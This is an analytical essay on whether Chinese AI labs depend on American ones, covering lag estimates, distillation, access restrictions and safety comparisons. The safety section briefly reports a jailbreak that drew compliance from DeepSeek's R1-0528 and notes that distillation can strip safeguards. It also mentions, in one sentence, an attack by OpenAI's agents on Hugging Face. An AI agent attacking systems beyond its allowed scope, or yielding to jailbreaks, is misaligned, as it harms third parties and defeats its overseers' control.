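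In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua published DAPO, their improvement on DeepSeek's GRPO. Wu had joined ByteDance a month earlier, but the work had probably begun before he came, so a difference between the company's methods before and after his arrival isn't enough to credit him with it. That comparison can't be made for a founder such as Yang, because Moonshot had no methods before him.

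A company that hires a famous researcher is usually spending more on chips and other staff at the same time, so the test also needs a comparison group. Suppose Tencent's models gained 1.0 point a month on the ECI in the year before Yao arrived and 1.6 points in the year after, while similar Chinese companies without such a hire went from 1.0 to 1.4. The general speed-up would then be 0.4 points a month. The remaining 0.2 points would reflect Yao and whatever else changed only at Tencent.

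Much else changed at Tencent. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. One of them, Feng Jiashi, now heads work on models that combine images and text. Tian was hired for the same field, so better results there wouldn't show which of them had helped. Yao's influence is more likely to be visible in Tencent's work on agents. If what he learned at OpenAI mattered, Tencent should have improved more at agent tasks than at, say, translation, and its records should show that it abandoned fewer approaches after costly trials.

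### A shared community or a dependence on OpenAI?

American training mainly shows that Chinese and American researchers belong to one community. They study at some of the same universities, write papers together and move in both directions between Chinese and American employers. Yang's years at Carnegie Mellon are good evidence that Moonshot owes something to American universities, but he would have learned much the same there if nobody had founded OpenAI.

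Hiring from OpenAI or Anthropic could explain a Chinese company's work only if the hiring came first. The known dates rule this out for the main results so far. DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, eight months before Yao left OpenAI, and he joined neither company. None of the four researchers in the table came from Anthropic.

Staff lists can't rule out informal contact. Yao and Tian both studied at Tsinghua, as did many people now at Chinese laboratories, and someone at OpenAI could tell a friend a useful secret over dinner. DeepSeek's failed attempts at tree search suggest that it had no such help with o1's method.

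Tencent is the Chinese developer that most plausibly depends on OpenAI through its staff. Yao would have had his Princeton doctorate and his published work on agents without OpenAI, but it was during his fifteen months there that he saw which of its experiments worked.

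## What does the gap between Chinese and American models show?

The lag between Chinese and American models is an unreliable measure of how much Chinese developers depend on American laboratories. Papers, outputs and recruits from those laboratories should all help Chinese developers catch up sooner, but a lag can also have causes unrelated to following American releases. Estimates of the lag for 2026 also vary widely, from eight months to almost nothing.

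### The main estimates

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months is based on daily comparisons from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one point ahead on the ECI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

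The same method gives a similar result for 1 September 2026. In Epoch AI's data from that date, an American model is still first, and the best Chinese model is Kimi K3, with 157.3 points. The first American model to score higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March, so the lag was just under six months.

The American government estimates a slightly longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

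Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) adds in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that the gap is slightly longer on simulated multi-step attacks than on tests of narrow skills.

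The blogger thezvi guesses that Kimi K3 is six months behind American models and thinks the lag is at least four. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary ECI score, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months from the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

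| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
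| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed", but it compares scores at one date instead of measuring the lag in months. It reports that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in Arena's blind comparisons in March 2026. The leading models had ratings of around 1,500, so the difference was about 40 points, enough for voters to prefer the American model 56 percent of the time. Even with such a small preference among voters, Chinese models could still be several months behind on harder tasks.

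### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier, according to CAISI. In CAISI's own tests, it came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three sets of mathematics problems. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. It also did much worse than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the organizers keep largely private. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished ones are better evidence of general ability.

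CAISI combines its results with a formula from school testing. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time. Epoch AI's ECI uses a related formula. The Artificial Analysis index instead averages its tests with fixed weights, and scaling01 points out that tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of it. Chinese models do well on these tests.

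The estimated gap also depends on how near-ties are treated. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open-weight model as caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated repetitions of the scoring. If the open-weight model's score must be higher, the same data give six months.

All these estimates use release dates, but laboratories finish models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. American companies also spend more time than Chinese ones on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could make the true gap a month longer than the measured one.

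The usual figures also give the age of the American model that a Chinese model has matched, not how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best. Mythos Preview scores 161 on the ECI by scaling01's estimate. In July, scaling01 projected from the trend that a Chinese model would reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The lag by the usual measure was about five months at the time.

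### Why a steady lag proves little

A Chinese developer could stay about seven months behind American developers because it takes that long to copy each of their advances. It could also stay that far behind without ever looking at their work, if it has fewer chips.

Suppose two countries improve their methods at the same rate and expand their computing power at the same rate, but one always has *k* times less computing power. If the combined effect of more chips and better methods is like multiplying computing power by *g* each year, the poorer country's lag in years is

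lag = log k / log g.

If each year training runs grow fourfold and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, *g* is 12. A country with a tenth of another's computing power would then always be about 11 months behind, even if neither learned from the other.

A tenfold difference in computing power is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V3, about a tenth of the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out two months later. It also estimates that training GPT-5 took 16 times as many calculations as training Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months after GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

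Export controls explain part of the difference. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips, but the United States barred its sale a year after the first ban. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in 2024, after new sales had become illegal, so the effects of a ban can take a year or more to appear.

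Chinese developers say that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

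These speakers have some interest in blaming chips, since that is less embarrassing than admitting to a shortage of ideas. But Liang also said in the same interview that the real gap was the difference between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people usually mentioned, and that China would always be a follower if this did not change.

The formula predicts a lag of about 11 months, but most measurements are between four and eight, which suggests that the shortage of chips isn't the only factor either. Chinese developers must either use their chips better than American developers do or save computing power by learning from American work. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 took only about a quarter more computing power to train than V3 had a year earlier, yet V3.2 scored 13 points higher. That gain must have come mainly from better methods and data, but the scores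 don't show whether these were DeepSeek's own.

### Did Chinese progress speed up after o1?

If Chinese developers follow American ones, a change in the pace of American progress should show up in China some months later. Epoch AI found that the best American models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year on the ECI between March 2023 and February 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since o1.

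The same method gives a different result for the Chinese models in the data. Five models set Chinese records between November 2023 and December 2024, from 01.AI's Yi-34B to DeepSeek-V3, and a straight line through their scores rises by 13.8 points a year. R1, released less than four weeks after V3, scored 6.6 points higher. A line through the 12 record-setting models from R1 to Kimi K3 rises by 10.7 points a year. Chinese record scores therefore jumped about four months after o1 but did not rise faster afterward than before.

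In the table, the longer lag is measured from the last American record that the Chinese model passed, and the shorter lag from the first American record above it. The true lag is between the two.

| Chinese model | Date | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
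| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

These lags are shorter than Epoch AI's averages partly because they apply only to release days. Between releases, a country's lag grows by one day each day.

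The jump in performance with R1 is the best evidence in the series that Chinese developers follow American releases. R1 came out soon after o1 and used the approach OpenAI had just shown to work. But reasoning training improves any developer's models, so a Chinese laboratory that had discovered it independently would have made a jump too, and only the timing suggests that this one followed from o1.

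R1 also arrived too soon to fit a rule that Chinese developers always need seven months. It scored almost 10 points higher than the best American model of seven months earlier, which scored 130. Training R1 from V3 took little computing power, so the shortage of chips was hardly a handicap, which may explain the quick response. OpenAI then used about ten times as much computing power to train o3 as it had used for o1, and the Chinese lag had grown to about seven months by November 2025. This is what one would expect if Chinese developers quickly adopt an idea when it takes little computing power but struggle once it takes much more.

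The older, non-reasoning models offer another test, because American progress on them was slow. A follower should slow down as it approaches the American frontier, because it has less left to copy, while an independent developer has no particular reason to. Chinese models gained 14 points a year while American non-reasoning models gained 6. In February 2025, GPT-4.5, the last American model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, scored 137.6. DeepSeek's update of V3 scored 137.1 a month later, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed both in July with 140.6.

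These results are weak evidence against the idea that Chinese developers can only trail. By 2025 American companies had moved most of their effort to reasoning models. DeepSeek and Moonshot could also use their own and other developers' reasoning models to improve models that answer without a long chain of thought.

### Was Kimi K3 on the Chinese trend?

Soon after K3 came out, its preliminary score of 155.5 appeared to fit the existing trend. The trend line from scaling01 for Moonshot's models rises 13.8 points a year and reaches about 155 on K3's launch date. If K3 was on trend, neither Claude Fable 5 nor a breakthrough by Moonshot was needed to explain its score.

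The later data make this less convincing. A line fitted to the 11 Chinese records from R1 to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which came out in May 2026, predicts 153.2 points for the best Chinese model in mid-July. K3's score in Epoch AI's September data is 157.3, with a 90 percent range of 154.7 to 159.7, so even the bottom of the range is above the line. Epoch AI also revised other models' scores, and both the line and K3's score use the revised data.

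Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, from early August, was also above that line, by almost 3 points, and DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro was above it by more than 1 point. Chinese progress seems to have sped up at several companies at once in the spring or summer of 2026. Copying is one possible cause, since Anthropic's largest accusation of distillation, against Alibaba, covers April to June. Bigger models are another, since Moonshot's K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4. A few months of data aren't enough to separate these causes or to show whether the faster pace will last.

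### What happened when American companies restricted access

A better test is whether Chinese developers slow down when they lose something they might depend on. American companies have restricted access several times. For three of these restrictions, the table compares the pace of Chinese record-setting models before and after. The dividing point is the last record set on or before the date of the restriction.

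| Restriction | Date | Chinese pace before, ECI points a year | Chinese pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks access from China | July 2024 | 13.9 (November 2023 to June 2024) | 14.1 (June to December 2024) |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies | September 2025 | 9.9 (January to July 2025) | 6.8 (July 2025 to January 2026) |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organizations | April 2026 | 12.6 (December 2025 to April 2026) | 23.7 (April to July 2026) |

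OpenAI had never officially offered its service in China, but many developers there used it until the company began blocking their requests on 9 July 2024. Chinese progress continued at the same pace afterward, even leaving out R1's jump in January 2025. But the block was far from complete, since Microsoft still sold OpenAI's models to some Chinese customers through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's security researchers also reportedly saw people linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in autumn 2024.

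Only Anthropic's ban was followed by a few months of slower gains in Chinese models' scores, and the slow period began before the ban. Claude was already unavailable in China when Anthropic extended the restriction in September 2025 to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese companies. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September and presumably trained mostly before the ban, improved on Alibaba's July model by only 0.2 points. The slowdown amounts to 1.6 points over six months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

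Other measurements from those months don't show a clear setback either. Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November, and CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the American leaders. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories distilled its models through resellers and fraudulent accounts, mostly around or after the ban. If those allegations are correct, the ban never cut off the laboratories' access to Anthropic's models.

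The effect of hiding reasoning is harder to test. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the day it announced the model, so there is no earlier period of open access for comparison. The announcement also gave competitors a reason to build reasoning models, which would have offset any loss from the hiding. Anthropic's models provide a slightly better test because the company showed users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but mostly summaries for Claude 4 from May. Chinese models gained at an annual rate of about 6 points from January to May and 9 points from May to September. By then, though, anyone could get complete chains of thought from R1.

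Mythos Preview is the clearest test of distillation. Only selected organizations could use it, so ordinary resellers presumably could not sell access to it, yet Chinese progress sped up. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about as strong on the ECI, only 16 days after Mythos Preview, on 23 April, and Chinese developers could have distilled that model instead.

Mythos had a clearer lead in developing software exploits. CAISI reports that it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than CAISI did. If Chinese developers depend on copying, they should be furthest behind on tasks like these. Kimi K3's result in a simulated 32-step attack fits that prediction. NIST found that it reached step 17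 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because CAISI found it closer to the American frontier on cyber tasks than overall. AISI also estimates that the cyber gap has narrowed since 2025. K3's weakness could also come from Moonshot's training priorities, and two models with opposite results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

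None of the restrictions hid what American models could do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities on the day it limited access, so Chinese developers still knew what was possible. To test the demonstration effect, a company would have to keep an advance entirely secret for a long time. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, but that was too short. Chinese developers have set a new record only about once every seven weeks since R1, so a six-week pause would not show up in their results.

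## Which claims about OpenAI and Anthropic could a Chinese comparison test?

Defenders of the leading American laboratories make three claims that Chinese progress might test. They say that others would have built the technology anyway, that a laboratory's releases do little to speed up its rivals, and that the laboratory they defend behaves more safely than whoever would replace it.

### Would others have built it anyway?

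Sam Altman made this argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, before OpenAI existed. He doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that “if it's going to happen anyway” it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was worried about an American company, and DeepSeek's record can't show what Google would have done without OpenAI.

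Anthropic's version, that powerful AI is “coming regardless”, doesn't name a country either, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often names China. He wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

Amodei's most detailed argument that Chinese progress was to be expected is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train than Sonnet had. DeepSeek's V3 was worse than Sonnet, by his estimate about twofold, so a cost eight times lower would have been “totally normal”. He expected American companies to make the same savings without copying DeepSeek. He also thought that several companies could build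 a model like R1 if they started from a strong pre-trained model.

Companies can follow the same trend by working independently or by copying each other, so a shared trend doesn't show which they did. Amodei's fourfold estimate describes a field in which everyone reads the same papers and tries the same products. If a Chinese company keeps up with that trend, its progress shows how fast the field moves with American laboratories in it.

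Critics also argue that the laboratories help create the race they cite. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that “nothing about the AI future is inevitable”, because regulation changes what is profitable, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to compete on safety, but thinks it also encourages them to race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes years of lobbying, including a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America must win the “AI War”.

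To show that American companies caused the Chinese effort, the critics need evidence that Chinese developers reacted to those companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had also considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and ChatGPT convinced its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

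This is one unnamed person's guess about one company, and other Chinese developers had started earlier. Zhipu and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. GLM-130B shows that Chinese developers didn't need ChatGPT to begin, but they may still have needed OpenAI, which had published GPT-3 two years before GLM-130B.

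### How long would it take without American releases?

The best American models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since o1. At that rate, a seven-month lag is worth

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8.2 points.

Suppose all American laboratories stopped releasing models, products, papers and test results tomorrow. The time Chinese developers would need to reach the last American model depends on how fast they could improve on their own:

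| Chinese pace without American releases | Time to gain 8.2 points |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7 months |
| 10.7 points a year (Chinese record-setting models from R1 to Kimi K3) | 9 months |
| 7 points a year | 14 months |
| 3.5 points a year | 28 months |

scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap, as opposed to the backward-looking one that the usual estimates measure. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for the claim that AI would have come anyway, but estimating it requires a forecast of the Chinese pace, and nobody has observed that pace without American releases.

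ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories. The estimate draws on IFP, a Washington think-tank, which found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation cuts this by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk adds other benefits of following, such as buying training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, similarly thinks that the gap could almost double without distillation.

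If Chinese developers took 13 months to gain 8.2 points, they gained about 7.5 points a year, close to the figure in the third row of the table. Beren would expect a higher figure. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he accepts that examples from frontier models give a new reasoning model a very good start, but he doesn't think distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. IFP's estimate also relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with small models, which had more to learn from a teacher than a leading model does.

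The table also leaves out that Chinese developers could keep learning from American models that were already public. They might therefore cover most of the 8.2 points at close to their present pace and slow down only afterwards. If their pace then halved, the next 14 points would take two years instead of one. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

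A delay of this length would matter by the laboratories' own standards. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that “even an extra year or two” before models reach critical levels, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If Chinese developers alone would have needed 14 or 28 months to reach the present level, American releases brought that level forward by about as much time as he hopes to gain. A laboratory therefore has to show that somebody else would have built the technology at about the same time, not just eventually.

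### What if only Anthropic were missing?

Chinese developers would lose much less if only Anthropic disappeared. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, so two to four would have remained without Anthropic. Only 16 days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a model about as strong.

Suppose, for illustration, that following American releases provides half of China's gain of 14 points a year, and that a third of this benefit comes from Anthropic's releases. If nothing could replace Anthropic's share, China's pace would fall by a third of 7 points, or about 2.3 points a year, and closing the gap of 8.2 points would take six weeks longer. If releases from OpenAI and Google replaced three quarters of what was lost, closing the gap would take only nine days longer.

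Claude would be hardest to replace in the tasks it does best. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese laboratories have gained most from American models in agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs tests on its own. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories had distilled from Claude “just to be fast” instead of building their own data systems. Those laboratories could have used GPT-5 or Gemini, but perhaps with worse results.

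The calculation also assumes that OpenAI and Google would have released the same models on the same dates without Anthropic. OpenAI may have worked faster because Anthropic was close behind, or more slowly because Anthropic drew away some of its staff. A comparison with Chinese models can't show which effect was larger, because both would have happened inside the United States.

### Do releases speed up rivals?

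Chinese dependence is the evidence for this claim. If MiniMax used Claude's answers to improve its coding models, then Anthropic sped up MiniMax by offering Claude to customers, even though Anthropic prohibited that use.

Neither company can easily deny such effects altogether. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the field, and Anthropic has long tried to limit what it demonstrates. Chinese releases also affect American developers. thezvi writes that DeepSeek's free R1 app, which displayed the model's reasoning, forced other laboratories to show their models' reasoning and bring some releases forward.

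Anthropic justifies its existence by saying that powerful AI is coming regardless. But in February 2026 it wrote that the advances of the Chinese laboratories it had accused "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) named three reasons why Chinese models are close to American ones: talented staff, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation. If Chinese laboratories got this far with Claude's help, their success can't show that the technology would have come without Claude.

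mtslive's *America First* finds the same tension in the wider debate, where people warn that China will overtake America and also that it copies American models. A company that only follows can't obviously take over when the leader slows down.

Both of Anthropic's statements can be true if they concern different questions. Powerful AI could be coming regardless of Anthropic but not regardless of the American industry as a whole, because without Anthropic, Chinese developers would have followed OpenAI and Google. Distillation would affect when Chinese developers reached each level, not whether they did. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. On that view, China would close the gap even without Claude if it had enough chips.

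This is the best defence of Anthropic's position, but it weakens two of its other arguments. The evidence that AI is "coming regardless" then has to come from OpenAI and Google, whose safety record Anthropic would need to beat. The threat from China also becomes less immediate. Anthropic estimates that closing the chip loopholes and stopping distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, an American decision not to build AI would not "simply" place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, as Amodei said it would, because those powers would first have to do without American chips and models.

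A laboratory can influence how much it helps its rivals. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent so far, and that it might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI could not limit o1's demonstration effect in this way, because the effect came from the launch itself.

The size of Anthropic's “significant part” remains unverified. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions but says outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved a model. If Beren is right that distillation has a small effect, Anthropic has done less to speed up its Chinese rivals than it fears, and their progress is better evidence that AI was coming anyway. Anthropic can't make the strongest version of both the argument that distillation helped its rivals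 and the argument that AI was coming anyway.

### Do American laboratories behave more safely?

Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American ones. Anthropic reports in *2028* that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a CAISI test in which a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and chose which figures to cite. The CAISI result is more useful than the publication count because it measures what a model does instead of what its developer has published.

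The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organization that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. It published these overall grades in 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
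| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

By December, Z.ai and DeepSeek had the same grade as xAI and Meta, so nationality explains only part of the difference. The choice of comparison also matters, because Anthropic did much better than DeepSeek but got the same letter as OpenAI. If Anthropic had never existed, most of its customers and staff would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google, so those are the companies to compare it with. A good grade doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. After the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that there had been similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

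Chinese safety commitments are not independent of American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined American and other companies in promising to publish such a framework, but it missed the February 2025 deadline. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar domestic commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework with warning thresholds and red lines similar to the American companies'.

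Amodei says Anthropic wants other companies to copy its safety practices, which he calls a “Race to the Top”. To the extent that Chinese developers have copied these practices, they are safer than they would have been without Anthropic, so a comparison with them understates Anthropic's contribution.

American laboratories may also have made Chinese ones less careful. Anthropic warns that a close race puts pressure on companies to release models without prudent testing, and Claude adds to that pressure for Chinese developers trying to catch up with it. Just Security notes that distillation can also weaken safeguards, because a student model may learn a teacher's skills without its restrictions. In both cases, a comparison with DeepSeek would make Anthropic look better than it should.

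The legal systems also differ. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public, and officials pay close attention to political content. DeepSeek therefore has to do a lot of testing that no American company does, but little of it concerns biological weapons or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in July 2025 that its index rewards self-regulation and disclosure, which are less common among Chinese companies and less necessary where the state already regulates. Two Chinese agencies do, however, want AI development monitored because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

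Commercial incentives also differ. Z.ai and Moonshot attract users by publishing weights, which lets anyone remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic sells access to large companies, and their demand for a reliable supplier gives it a business reason to be careful. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so publishing one is no longer good evidence of a company's character.

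A better comparison would give the same requests to Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability, with OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a possible American choice, and count the harmful answers. This would remove the differences in access and in whether the weights are public, but not the differences in law or in what the companies had learned from each other.

### Would slowing American laboratories slow Chinese ones?

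David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that “every month counts”. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that an American slowdown would be less dangerous than he assumed, because China couldn't keep up without American help. mtslive suggests that slowing American models alone might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty, but admits that this is speculation.

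The table covers a scenario in which American laboratories start with a lead of 8.2 ECI points and cut their pace from 14 points a year to seven. It assumes that any gain Chinese developers get from following them falls in proportion to the American pace.

| Source of China's 14 points a year | New Chinese pace | Time until the American lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| All from its own work | 14 | 14 months |
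| Half from following | 10.5 | 28 months |
| All from following | 7 | The lead remains |

Even at half dependence, Chinese developers would catch up in a little over two years. A slowdown could therefore last long enough to be useful, but not indefinitely.

ChinaTalk considers two gentler policies. The first would limit the computing power laboratories may use. Each step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so losing some sets a laboratory back less than it might seem. If growth in computing power and better methods together multiply effective computing power by 12 a year, as in the earlier example, halving a laboratory's computing power sets it back by about 3.3 months. The second would test finished models for longer before release. If following American releases saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra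 six, Chinese developers also have to wait six months for new models to learn from, so the gap hardly changes. But the American companies could still improve their models in private, so the delay would allow more testing without slowing AI development.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America's tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. This would justify mandatory testing, but not a long slowdown.

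The main objection to a slowdown is that Chinese developers might keep going. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei calls this the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, and that Trump rejects a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. If Beren is right, Chinese developers would also be closer to the first row of the table than the second.

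Dependence could also disappear. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that he also thought ByteDance could never overtake Claude by copying it. If other companies do the same, an American slowdown will hold them back less.

Amodei's own proposals would have a similar effect. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to crack down on distillation and keep their lead "as large as possible". Suppose Chinese developers get half their progress from following American companies, and a crackdown ends that half. They would then gain seven points a year whatever American companies did. The Americans could cut their pace to seven points without losing their lead, but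 doing so would no longer slow Chinese developers.

The United States has restricted the renting of chips abroad, and American companies have made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware reported late in 2026 that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind after these measures. Because the two measures came at about the same time, a wider gap wouldn't show how much of the loss came from limiting distillation. A slowdown in American releases while the restrictions stayed the same would be a clearer test.
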